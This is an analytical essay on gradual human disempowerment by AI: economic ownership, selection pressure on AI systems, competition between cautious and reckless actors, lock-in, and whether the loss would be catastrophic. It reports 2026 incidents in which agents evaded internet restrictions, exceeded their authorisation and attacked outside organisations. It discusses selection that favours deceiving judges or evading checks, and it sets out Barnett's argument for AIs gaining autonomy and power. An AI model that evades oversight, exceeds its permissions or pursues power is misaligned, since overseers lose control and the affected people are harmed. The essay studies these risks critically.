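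In an interview for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, Rob Wiblin put the objection to David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of Kulveit's paper. If people own all the AI systems, Wiblin asked, won't the profits go to people and make them richer and more powerful than ever?

Duvenaud answered with the example of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, it owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to others. He imagines a small group of people who legally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times as large as today's economy. These owners produce nothing and do not understand how the machine economy works, and he doubts that those who run it would respect their property forever.

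Duvenaud thinks such people might live in luxury for a long time. They would be in danger once the machine economy had grown so much that land or energy became scarce again. A family might now spend a fifth of its income on food and housing. If its income rose tenfold and those prices rose a hundredfold, its whole income would buy only half as much food and housing as it buys now. Duvenaud also expects moral pressure, because people's claim to an acre where a few dozen of them live might come to seem selfish if the same acre could support millions of digital minds.

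He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" in which people fail to keep even a small rent. In an economy a thousand times as large as today's, a rent of a tenth of one per cent would equal everything the world now produces. Paying it would cost the machine economy very little, so there is good reason to expect that people could stay comfortable for a long time.

The example of the aristocracy also supports his case only in part. Landowners suffered when cheap American grain reduced farm rents from the 1870s, but the Grosvenor family, which owned the land under Mayfair and Belgravia in London, is still among the richest in Britain. Owners of something that stayed scarce did well without having to contribute anything. Investors today can also spread their money across thousands of companies far more easily than a landowner could in 1800.

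### What protects an idle owner

The law already protects many owners who do no work for their income, including heirs and retired shareholders. They benefit from rules that working people also want, since a court that let someone seize an heir's shares would alarm anyone with savings. The protection can fail when owners lose political support. After the Second World War, Japan's government, under American occupation, made landlords sell most of the farmland they rented out, and inflation soon made the payments almost worthless.

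In Japan the land went to tenant farmers, so it still belonged to people. Humanity as a whole would lose out only if wealth passed to AI systems, or to institutions that no longer served anyone in particular.

A commenter on LessWrong named three conditions under which he thought this would not happen. AI systems would have to be honest enough that their makers could prevent serious lying and tampering with measurements. They could not have strong property rights until people had good reason to trust them, so that the profits still belonged to human owners. And there could be no global war so desperate that people risked humanity's survival. Under these conditions, he argued, owners would know what their AI systems were doing and could redirect them, and he asked how shareholders would then ever lose their purchasing power.

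One of the paper's authors replied that AI systems could gain control of property without owning it, because competition would lead owners to let them decide how to invest. Most shareholders, the author added, already know little about what their companies do. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that companies still largely serve their shareholders, who get the profits without following every decision. His answer is convincing while owners can sell their shares or replace the managers. It is weaker if every alternative manager is an AI system that the owners cannot judge, because their right to the profits depends on accounts they cannot check.

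Even if human ownership lasted, most people would own very little. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of US households hold nearly nine tenths of corporate shares and mutual funds, excluding pensions, while the poorer half hold about 1 per cent. Suppose the poorer half received a quarter of all pay and 1 per cent of all profits in the economy described earlier.

| | Output 100, pay 60 | Output 1,000, pay 60 | Output 1,000, pay 20 |
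|---|---|---|---|
| Their pay | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Their profits | 0.4 | 9.4 | 9.8 |
| Their total income | 15.4 | 24.4 | 14.8 |
| Their share of output | 15.4% | 2.4% | 1.5% |

If the economy grew tenfold and pay held steady, they would be more than 50% richer, although their share of the economy would shrink to about a sixth of what it was. If pay fell to a third of its earlier level, they would be slightly poorer. Thompson and colleagues warn that such inequality could give the shareholders of AI companies overwhelming political power, which they could use to change how income is divided.

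Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. A country with large data centres could do this through taxes or a public fund. A country without them would have little power to tax foreign AI companies, and its citizens might lose their wages without gaining a claim on the profits. The country's best chance of securing such a claim would be to negotiate while the companies still needed its labour, minerals or customers.

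## Whether people could stop or turn back

Some people would like to see how AI turns out before deciding whether to keep it. Premise 4 is that competition will prevent them from stopping or turning back. *Stopping* means refusing to hand over more work or to release more powerful systems, and *turning back* means taking work away from AI systems that already do it. A company that cancels next year's model has stopped but not turned back, because its customers go on using this year's model.

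### Selection without a plan

The English writer Samuel Butler published an early version of the argument in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. He suggested that machines were evolving as animals do, but through people's choices instead of natural selection, since people build more of the machines that serve them well and keep improving them. He thought this would eventually lead to machines ruling the world. He expected them to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would need people to build, fuel and repair them.

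Butler then proposed destroying every machine at once. If that was impossible, he wrote, it proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". But it would show only that people depended on machines, not that they had lost control of them. Britain in 1863 could not have scrapped all its railways and steam pumps without terrible hardship, but engineers could stop any one of them and Parliament could regulate them all.

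Butler reused the letter in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man*. In the novel, the opponents of machines win a long civil war and destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years.

The modern version comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions named by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Selection occurs wherever

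- individuals differ from one another (*variation*),
- later individuals resemble earlier ones (*retention*), and
- some kinds spread faster than others (*differential fitness*).

These conditions do not require genes, or even life. AI systems arguably meet all three already, since companies offer different models, build new ones with the code, data and methods of old ones, and copy whatever sells.

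The AI systems that spread may not be the ones people would choose on reflection. Hendrycks compares a system that is easy to switch off with one so built into daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. People are more likely to remove the first, so the second kind becomes more common, even if nobody intended this and neither system is trying to survive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the AI systems in a country's public offices are easy to remove and half are hard. If the hard ones spread 20 per cent faster each year because fewer offices drop them, they will make up 86 per cent of the total after ten years. Now suppose a law requires offices to buy only systems they can replace within a month. Selection still operates, but it now favours the easy ones. If those spread 20 per cent faster each year, the hard ones will fall to 14 per cent after ten years.

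Hendrycks doubts that people will keep such rules in force. A company might instruct its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Careful developers would therefore not be enough, because less careful ones would outcompete them. He accepts that companies and countries could halt the process, but says they would have to coordinate to an unprecedented degree.

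He calls the traits that win in this way "selfish", using the word very broadly. An AI system that takes over a job and leaves someone unemployed often counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also counts a system that helps people develop more intelligent AI if the new AI happens to be harder to understand. Selfishness in this sense is easy to find, but it is poor evidence that AI systems will be hostile.

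One of Hendrycks's examples counts partly against him. Microsoft made Internet Explorer difficult to remove from its computers, and some websites would not work without it. People abandoned it anyway because other browsers were faster and safer, and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. But they all switched to another browser and depended on the web as much as ever.

### Who decides which systems spread

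*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the comparison with animals. Animals evolved a drive to acquire resources and overpower rivals because they had to compete for what they needed. People select AI systems for usefulness, which should make them submissive or even sycophantic, but not domineering. Hammond and colleagues likewise say that the most obvious selection pressure on today's leading systems is the training objective, the score that developers choose and then adjust a model to improve.

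This is a good reply to the fear that AI systems will evolve a wish to rule, but premise 4 does not depend on that fear. An office may find it impossible to give up a system because everyone who uses it likes it.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a future in which AI systems design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each system gets. A system's fitness is whatever people choose to reward. Fitness will not necessarily rise, because a successor may be very different from its parent, and in one of Harris's examples it shrinks towards zero. But fitness converges on the highest level the systems can reach if it has an upper limit and every system has some minimum chance of producing a line of faithful copies.

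That would be good news if people rewarded the right things. But if a system can win computing power by deceiving its judges as well as by being capable, selection will favour both traits. Harris therefore suggests rewarding performance on well-defined tasks rather than relying on human judgment. This would make deception less useful, but Christiano's worry about easily measured goals would apply again, since many of the things people want from a tax office or a court are not well-defined tasks.

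*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines Butler's hope that machines would be kind to people because the machines needed them. In its model, related AI systems share code and equipment, so they tend to fail together, and people help to restore them afterwards. A family of systems that spends some of its resources on helping people grows more slowly in normal years. But if people restore the helpful systems first, that family recovers better after a failure and can outgrow its competitors in the long run.

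Butler's hope therefore comes true only if people can tell which systems have helped them and the systems still need people to restore them. If people judge too inaccurately, or the systems become good enough at restoring themselves, selection favours systems that give no help at all. People may also stop judging, because it takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. This resembles the problem in premise 4, where each office leaves it to others to check the supplier they all use.

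Control by force also has limits in the model. If people restrict systems that seem unhelpful but cannot judge them reliably, very strong penalties can favour systems that evade the checks. Any good behaviour that the restrictions produce may fade once people lift them. A more reassuring result is that AI systems in the model cannot drive the human population to zero as long as they cannot restore themselves, because they would lose their repairers as that population shrank.

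Lo and Zhao derive all this from assumptions, not from observations of real AI systems, so their model cannot show how much time people have. It does show that people would lose the ability to steer AI by rewarding good systems once those systems no longer needed anything people provide.

### Firms that nobody can shut down

Competition between companies could have a similar effect without any evolution in the AI systems. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines software that manages staff better than managers do. Companies that do not use it fall behind. The most automated ones begin to trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from the rest of the economy. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so it is hard to prove in court that they do harm. Their directors can no longer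 tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Eventually the companies use up farmland, water and air that people need and machines do not.

Critch, an AI safety researcher, tells several versions of the story. In one, managers lose their jobs first, and in another, engineers do. In a third, governments respond by demanding detailed reports from the companies and their banks. Some countries then relax the rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries follow them or lose influence. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

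The ending is always the same because the pressure to produce more at lower cost does not depend on who gives in to it first. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep walking and he hurries to catch up. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may be easier than persuading one person to leave it. Similarly, closing one company would achieve little, but changing the rules for all companies might work. Critch adds that such processes can also be good, and that some industries have competed to be safer.

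Speed alone does not explain why people would lose control of such companies, since the profits could still go to human shareholders. Critch also has to assume that the companies' goals would diverge from their owners' interests and that a company that prevented this would be at a serious disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage is the main issue.

### The price of keeping people in charge

In an exchange with Greenblatt on LessWrong, David Krueger illustrated the problem with two competing teams of people and AI systems. Whichever team is more powerful at the end of the week survives. One asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by then. The other asks for the same thing, on condition that its human members are sure to remain in charge. Krueger predicted that the first team would win, but that its humans would no longer be in power.

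Greenblatt asked why only one team should survive. If both can, what matters is how much the careful team loses each week and whether the loss continues. Suppose that both teams start with equal resources, that the reckless team's resources grow by a rate *r* each week and the careful team's by a rate *c*, and that neither attacks the other. After *t* weeks,

careful team's share = (1 + *c*)^*t* / [(1 + *c*)^*t* + (1 + *r*)^*t*].

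The following figures are only an illustration. The reckless team grows by 3 per cent a week throughout.

| What the careful team gives up | Share after 260 weeks | Share after 520 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| All growth for 4 weeks, once | 47% | 47% |
| All growth for 26 weeks, once | 32% | 32% |
| A tenth of a point of growth, always (2.9% a week) | 44% | 38% |
| A full point of growth, always (2% a week) | 7% | 0.6% |

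A half-year halt greatly reduces the careful team's share of resources, but the share then stays the same. If caution permanently slows the team's growth, its share keeps falling, and falls faster if the slowdown is greater. Even growing at 2 per cent a week, the careful team would be about 170 times as rich after five years as it was at the start, so a falling share need not make it poor. It would be in danger if the reckless team bid up the prices of things the careful team needed, or used its larger resources against it.

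Greenblatt expected caution to put a team at almost no competitive disadvantage once developers can make AI systems faithfully serve particular people. The careful team's AI could then compete exactly as the reckless team's does, while the people it serves decide how to use what it gains. In his view, making AI trustworthy would at worst require a single delay.

Greenblatt also worked out how much a single delay could hurt a careful team if the winner took everything. In his example, the team is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and it stops for one month to make its AI safe. It then finishes first in a third of cases. If the month's work succeeds half the time, the team wins with a safe AI in one case out of six, compared with one in two if its AI had been safe without the extra month. He regarded this as a danger of badly aligned AI, not of gradual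 disempowerment.

Even a perfectly aligned system is risky to trust until someone has checked it, and Krueger expected thorough checks to keep taking a lot of resources. A team willing to use a system because it seemed fine would gain a small advantage each time. The software company whose reviewers could not keep up with its AI fits his description, but it measured no harm when they read less of the AI's work, so some of the checking may be unnecessary.

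Another participant compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One employs a person for $5,000 and five AI workers for the rest, while the other employs ten AI workers. If each AI worker is as productive as the person, the second company produces two thirds more, and investors will prefer it. This makes it hard for people to keep their jobs, but keeping them alive would cost much less than employing them. One estimate in the discussion put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1 per cent of the world's output. That is about 40 cents a day per person, which buys little more than staple foods, but the same amount would be a smaller share of a larger economy.

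The model's results support premise 4 only if keeping people in charge puts a team at a disadvantage every week and nobody penalizes the reckless team. In the model, neither team faces a strike, a tax or a new law.

### Resistance

Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios share this fault, which he attributes to *technological determinism*. The strong form of this view holds that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. A weaker form accepts that society also influences technology, but holds that technology has more influence. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's metaphor, in which a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

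The dispute is much older than the debate about AI, and two of the writers Jedlička cites held more complicated views than the label "determinist" suggests. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described how people adapt their aims to the machines they already have. But he also proposed that groups agree to disconnect chosen technologies for a time, to find out how much they depended on them. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, argued in a 2015 article that military and economic competition can push societies along similar paths, whatever individuals would prefer. His argument is very close to premise 4 and does not rely on technology having a logic of its own, so calling the premise determinist does not refute it. Whether the premise holds depends on how strong the competition is.

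People have fought against machines before. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, until the government sent in thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Farm labourers had more success in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. They destroyed threshing machines across southern England, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale for some time. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for almost five months and won limits on how studios may use AI to write scripts.

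Jedlička expects larger conflicts. People whose jobs or investments depend on AI may form one political bloc, and people who have lost work or freedom because of it may form another. Highly skilled workers may organise better than earlier victims of automation did. He also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could change society before such AI exists, which he calls a "social singularity". A warning that people will lose control might prove false because it led them to restrict AI in time.

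He makes a strong case that the spread of AI will meet opposition, but a much weaker one that the opposition will succeed. The screenwriters won because studios could not make new films and series without them, so a movement that waits until most jobs are gone may have little to bargain with. Everyone who lives off the AI economy would also oppose it, much as in Critch's third version.

Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades, and that past escapes from technological traps do not guarantee another. Events might even follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out. His critique gives good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or happen in the same way everywhere, but less reason to think that people would win in the end.

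### Lock-in

*Lock-in* occurs when a choice becomes hard to reverse because so much else has come to depend on it. Jedlička's example is railway gauge, the distance between the rails. British companies built lines of different widths until Parliament required one gauge for most new passenger lines in 1846. Most of the world's railways still use that gauge, although engineers at the time had good arguments for a wider one.

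He expects early decisions about AI to last in a similar way. Companies build new models with the data, methods and rules of older ones, so a choice made in a hurry in 2023 may affect systems in 2040.

People can escape lock-in by acting together. Most railways in the American South had a wider gauge than those in the North, and no company wanted to change alone because its trains would no longer fit its neighbours' tracks. In 1886, after agreeing on a date, the companies moved the rails on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. Their task was relatively easy, however, because they were joining the majority and still had thousands of workers who knew how to lay track.

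AI could produce two kinds of lock-in. If every ministry would like to keep human auditors but none can do so alone, an agreement between governments can solve the problem within months. But if no auditors are left, an agreement can only start the long process of training new ones.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that while a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. For example, people had rebuilt cities around the car before anyone understood its effect on the climate.

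### The pauses and pledges of 2026

The behaviour of AI companies in 2026 supports both sides. In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic thus adopted the reasoning of premise 4, which it had promised to resist.

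Yet Anthropic did pause some work that summer, after its models had broken into real organisations. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

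OpenAI went further in September, saying it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. An agent had got around internet restrictions during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Anthropic had released a new model days earlier, and Google announced one two days after the news.

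A company can therefore hold back a valuable product while its rivals press ahead, which refutes the strongest version of premise 4. But most of these delays were short, like the four-week halt in the table, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after it resumed its largest training run. The companies were also responding to an emergency, which the slow loss of auditors or caseworkers does not cause. Their own agents had attacked outsiders, and further attacks could have brought lawsuits and new regulation, so the companies had an obvious reason to act.

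Some company leaders now want a collective slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed and promised to match that commitment, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier, Trump had said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

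Laws bind rivals equally, so they could remove the disadvantage of being careful. California's law on advanced AI took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These rules should help people notice problems, but they do not limit how much hospitals or ministries can depend on AI. The European Union's AI Act comes closer, because it requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In July 2026, however, the EU postponed the Act's requirements for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

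These pauses all concerned new or experimental systems, not ones that a hospital or bank was already using. When the American government removed Claude, it tested only whether it could change suppliers. The events of 2026 are therefore fairly good evidence that companies can stop for a while, but almost no evidence about whether a society could give up AI it already depends on.

### How the world gave up CFCs

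Countries have turned back from a technology they depended on. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap and safe to handle, and by the 1970s manufacturers worldwide used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Producers disputed the science for years. In 1985 British researchers reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required countries to halve their use of CFCs. Governments soon tightened the agreement, and rich countries ended almost all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

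Competition could have wrecked the Montreal Protocol, since a country that kept making CFCs might have taken customers from countries that stopped. The protocol prevented this by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, while a fund paid for poorer countries to change their factories. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

An agreement to limit AI could copy these measures. For instance, countries could refuse to buy services from companies that put AI in charge of courts or tax offices without enough trained people to check it. But cheating would be harder to detect. When factories in eastern China secretly used a banned CFC in the 2010s, scientists discovered the gas in air samples from thousands of miles away. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they can't tell from outside whether the official who signs a tax assessment has read it.

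Chemical companies also developed other refrigerants to replace CFCs, so families kept their refrigerators and most never noticed the change. An office that wanted to stop using AI altogether, and not just change suppliers, would need trained people to replace it, and it might have none left.

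## Whether a lasting loss of influence would be a catastrophe

Someone can expect people to lose their influence permanently and still deny that this would be a catastrophe. Much depends on whether people would also lose their livelihoods.

### Two routes to catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues allow for both relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable, and absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot meet their basic needs.

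The argument from absolute disempowerment makes two factual assumptions, that the AI economy will grow until it competes for the land and energy people need to live, and that nobody will reserve a share for them. The share of energy would be tiny, since people use about 20 terawatts of power, or roughly 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But farming takes up nearly half of all habitable land. Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction because human flourishing requires substantial resources on a global scale. Extinction would also require that no group of people kept enough land to feed itself, which is much less likely than widespread poverty.

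The argument from relative disempowerment depends on a value judgment. In this scenario people lose the power to choose but nobody starves, so the outcome is a catastrophe only if that loss is terrible in itself or leaves people with a far worse future than they could have had.

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who thinks wages could fall below subsistence, criticised the definition of disempowerment in the paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He wrote that it did not separate a world where people receive less than 1 per cent of all income but live well from much worse outcomes. He considered the first acceptable and roughly what he expected, and the others less likely. An author who does not separate them can leave readers fearing the terrible outcomes after showing only that the mild one is likely.

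In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales argues that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is speculative. The most obviously catastrophic outcomes are therefore the hardest to show to be likely.

### A comfortable population without a say

In a hypothetical world, AI systems run every government and company. People live to 120 in good health, and nobody is poor or afraid. People still hold elections, but the systems carry on as before whoever wins, because no elected politician understands the systems' decisions well enough to change them.

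Each individual in this world has lost very little influence. The statistician Andrew Gelman and two co-authors estimated that an American voter in 2008 had, on average, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the presidential election. Most people have even less influence over foreign wars or the world economy. If having no influence on world events were a catastrophe, most people would already be living through one.

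But voters rely on their collective power, not on that tiny chance. Millions of people who are tired of a government can remove it together, and journalists and judges can restrain it in the meantime. The people in the imagined world have lost this power. If the systems began to neglect something people cared about, such as the survival of small languages, people could complain but could not change the systems' course.

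People who had lost their influence might also be unable to act on a change of mind. In 1800, slavery was legal in much of the world and hardly any women could vote. A machine that permanently satisfied the preferences of the people then in power would have preserved both injustices. Later generations ended them by arguing, organising and sometimes fighting, and they needed influence to turn their new convictions into law.

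The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. The people in the imagined world would be unfree in the same way, even if the systems always treated them well. But a utilitarian who cares only about how well people's lives go might see no loss.

If someone could guarantee that the systems would always treat people well and keep improving their understanding of what is good for people, then people would no longer need the power to correct mistakes. Only Pettit's complaint would remain, and philosophers disagree about how much it matters. But nobody can guarantee this, so one can object to the imagined world without accepting Pettit's theory of freedom.

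Some people who are already well off do want political influence. Hong Kong is rich and has one of the highest life expectancies in the world, but its residents have never been able to vote their government out. In June 2019 a crowd marched against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. The police counted 338,000 people at the peak, and the organisers claimed nearly two million. But the marchers also feared unfair trials, so they were not demanding influence only for its own sake.

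### What Ord's definition covers

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes an existential catastrophe as one in which humanity loses its potential by "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Such catastrophes include extinction, permanent collapse and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

Under this definition, the harm is the loss of futures that people can no longer reach, so the catastrophe can happen before anyone suffers. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz similarly distinguishes the point when people die from the earlier point when they can no longer avoid it. The imagined world is past the earlier point, although everyone in it is well.

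Loss of choice does not quite meet Ord's definition, though, because the remaining futures must also be bad. Suppose that people who keep control are equally likely to end up with a future worth 90 points or one worth 10, an average of 50. If AI systems fix the future at 60 points, people lose their chance of the best outcome but do better than that average. If the systems fix it at 5, people lose nearly everything they could have achieved. A comfortable world that people cannot change could be closer to 60 or to 5, depending on how much better a future they would otherwise have made, which nobody knows.

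The argument also requires the loss to be permanent. No government has lasted forever, partly because rulers die and soldiers desert them. AI systems do not grow old, and an automated state might not need soldiers, so the fall of past governments is weaker evidence than it seems that an AI-run order would end too. But nobody has shown that such an order would never break down.

People can also disagree about what "humanity" includes. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are existential risks just about humanity*, quotes Ord as saying that the term should include any new kinds of moral agents that people create. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers the case in which another species replaces humans but shares the properties that made them special, which she takes to be intelligence and sentience. She therefore considers defining the catastrophe in terms of intelligent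 and sentient life instead of the human species. If AIs had both properties, a future that belonged mostly to them might not be an existential catastrophe.

### The case for a peaceful decline

Barnett argues that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be a good thing. He said so on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2025, in a comment on Kulveit and colleagues' paper. Three weeks earlier he had posted the full argument there in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025), which distinguishes peaceful from violent disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, people's share of wealth and decision-making shrinks, but they keep their rights and may grow richer. It would not be peaceful if AIs stole people's property or made the planet too hot for them. Elsewhere he has said that mass destitution would be bad even if the AIs had broken no law, but he expects enough abundance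 to prevent it.

Barnett's moral argument starts from the principle that a being's right to freedom depends on the kind of mind it has, not the material that mind runs on. He expects advanced AIs to have complex preferences of their own, and perhaps conscious experiences. Consciousness seems to be widespread among animals, so he thinks it may arise easily in AIs that behave in similar ways. Parents let their children grow up, become powerful and pursue goals the parents do not share, and he sees no good reason to deny the same freedom to an AI with a comparable mind.

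Other philosophers defend parts of this. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza start from the idea that one being deserves less moral consideration than another only if there is a relevant difference between them. They worry about human-grade AIs designed to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their makers. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Barnett asks readers to imagine something that would horrify most people: parents who order a genetically engineered child to serve them and have its mind rewritten whenever it develops wishes of its own.

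These arguments give good reason not to mistreat AIs that have minds of this kind, but they do not show that such AIs should have most of the power. A mother can respect her adult son's independence without letting him run her household. Equal treatment is also harder to define for beings that anyone can copy. If every AI had a vote, a company could win an election by making a billion copies of one that agreed with it.

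Lukas Finnveden, replying to Barnett on the forum, raised a similar problem with a basic income for AIs, since anyone could bankrupt the state by creating more of them. He also questioned Barnett's comparison of humans with the aristocrats who lost their dominance during the Industrial Revolution. He pointed out that commoners gained wealth by earning wages, whereas competition between countless copies would push AIs' pay down to the cost of running them. Barnett answered that AIs might earn more than that while they were scarce, or if regulation limited their numbers. If Finnveden is right, people would keep most of the wealth unless they chose to give it away, and the peaceful decline Barnett describes might not happen.

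### AIs as descendants

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion from evolution. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that future AIs will be humanity's descendants, though people fear them as if they were invading aliens. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever in her shapes how she and her descendants behave, and he thinks humans now pass on most of this through culture, not DNA. AIs that learn friendship, music, law and a love of liberty from people would therefore inherit people's genes in this sense. He compares the fear of AIs to a proposal to keep everyone on Earth because settlers in space might one day become more powerful. Those settlers do not exist yet, and any who ever do will be descended from people on Earth.

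Hanson says he means "descendants" literally. His blog post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* defines a thing's descendants as the similar things it causes to exist, which can include the novels a writer inspires and even a pebble that another pebble sets moving. This broad definition weakens his argument, because nobody has a reason to care about a pebble's descendants. Hanson replies that some descendants deserve more support than others, especially those that inherit many of our features and do little harm to our other descendants. But then similarity and good behaviour matter more than descent, and it is uncertain whether AIs will resemble us or behave well. Readers also objected that people love particular children and feel close to beings who experience life as they do, and that descent alone does not create these attachments.

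Wanting things that natural selection does not favour is not a mistake either. People who use contraception have fewer descendants than they could, and few regret it for that reason.

Carlsmith replies to Hanson in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*. He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from AIs that fit into the human economy to AIs with humanlike values. But Carlsmith takes seriously Hanson's point that human values would go on changing even without AI. People 1,000 years from now might want things that would appal us, so keeping humans in charge does not ensure a future that people today would like.

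Carlsmith replies that if our descendants' values would horrify us even after careful reflection, we have a reason to take more care over the future. He gives the example of Aristotle, who defended slavery. If good arguments could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, abolition was an improvement even by his own standards. Continued human influence is valuable partly because people can change their minds for good reasons, and nobody knows whether AIs will do the same.

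### Replies to the case for decline

Another commenter on Barnett's post, Guillaume Corlouer, objected that an AI might plan and act brilliantly without experiencing anything, and that nobody has a theory of consciousness that could settle whether it does. If AIs experience nothing, a civilisation of them might contain nobody whose life went well or badly. Barnett leans towards a form of utilitarianism in which preferences matter whether or not anyone feels anything. That disagreement is about what has value, so better brain science would not resolve it.

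AIs might also have experiences but worthless aims. A commenter on *Are we confident that superintelligent artificial intelligence disempowering humans would be bad?* argued that aims drawn at random from all possible ones would probably be worse than human aims, even from an impartial point of view. AIs' aims are not random, since developers train them on human writing and human judgments, but that training can make them too compliant. One reader told Barnett that if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had legal rights, it would sign them all over to Anthropic if asked politely. Giving power to AIs like that would in practice give it to their makers.

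People alive today also have claims. They can accept that AIs' interests count and still insist on a say in what happens to their own countries, just as a woman may refuse to give a stranger her house without proving that her life is worth more than his. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for a new humanism to oppose people it labels "AI successionists". Barnett's position is milder than that label suggests, because he expects existing people to benefit.

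The most practical objection is that people without bargaining power would depend on goodwill. In the discussion of Kulveit's paper, Ian Turner asked Barnett what people could offer AIs in trade if machines did almost everything better. Barnett replied that people would still own property and that the law would protect it. Turner asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats.

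Chimpanzees never had laws or property, so a human example is a better test. In 1887 the United States began dividing Native American reservations into individual plots and opening much of the remaining land to settlers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1903 that Congress could override treaties with Native Americans. Their land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934. The rules that protect heirs and retired shareholders also protect more powerful people. But AIs or their owners might make separate rules for humans who contributed nothing, just as Congress made separate rules for Native Americans.

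### How much of the premise holds

Even a small risk matters if it recurs for long enough. *What is existential security* makes this point about existential risk in general, and it also applies to people who live comfortably but have no influence. Suppose the AI systems had a 1 per cent chance each century of starting to treat people badly, and people could not reverse the change. The chance that the systems still treated them well after 10,000 years would be 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 per cent. If people could reverse nine out of ten such changes, the chance would be about 90 per cent.

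People in charge of their own affairs also make terrible mistakes, and AI systems might prevent some of them. If human control added a 2 per cent risk of an irreversible disaster each century, such as a nuclear war, the chance of a good outcome after 10,000 years would fall to about 12 per cent. A defender of premise 5 can reply that people could use AI systems to prevent wars while keeping the power to correct those systems. That is plausible only if people can do both at once, which premises 3 and 4 give some reason to doubt.

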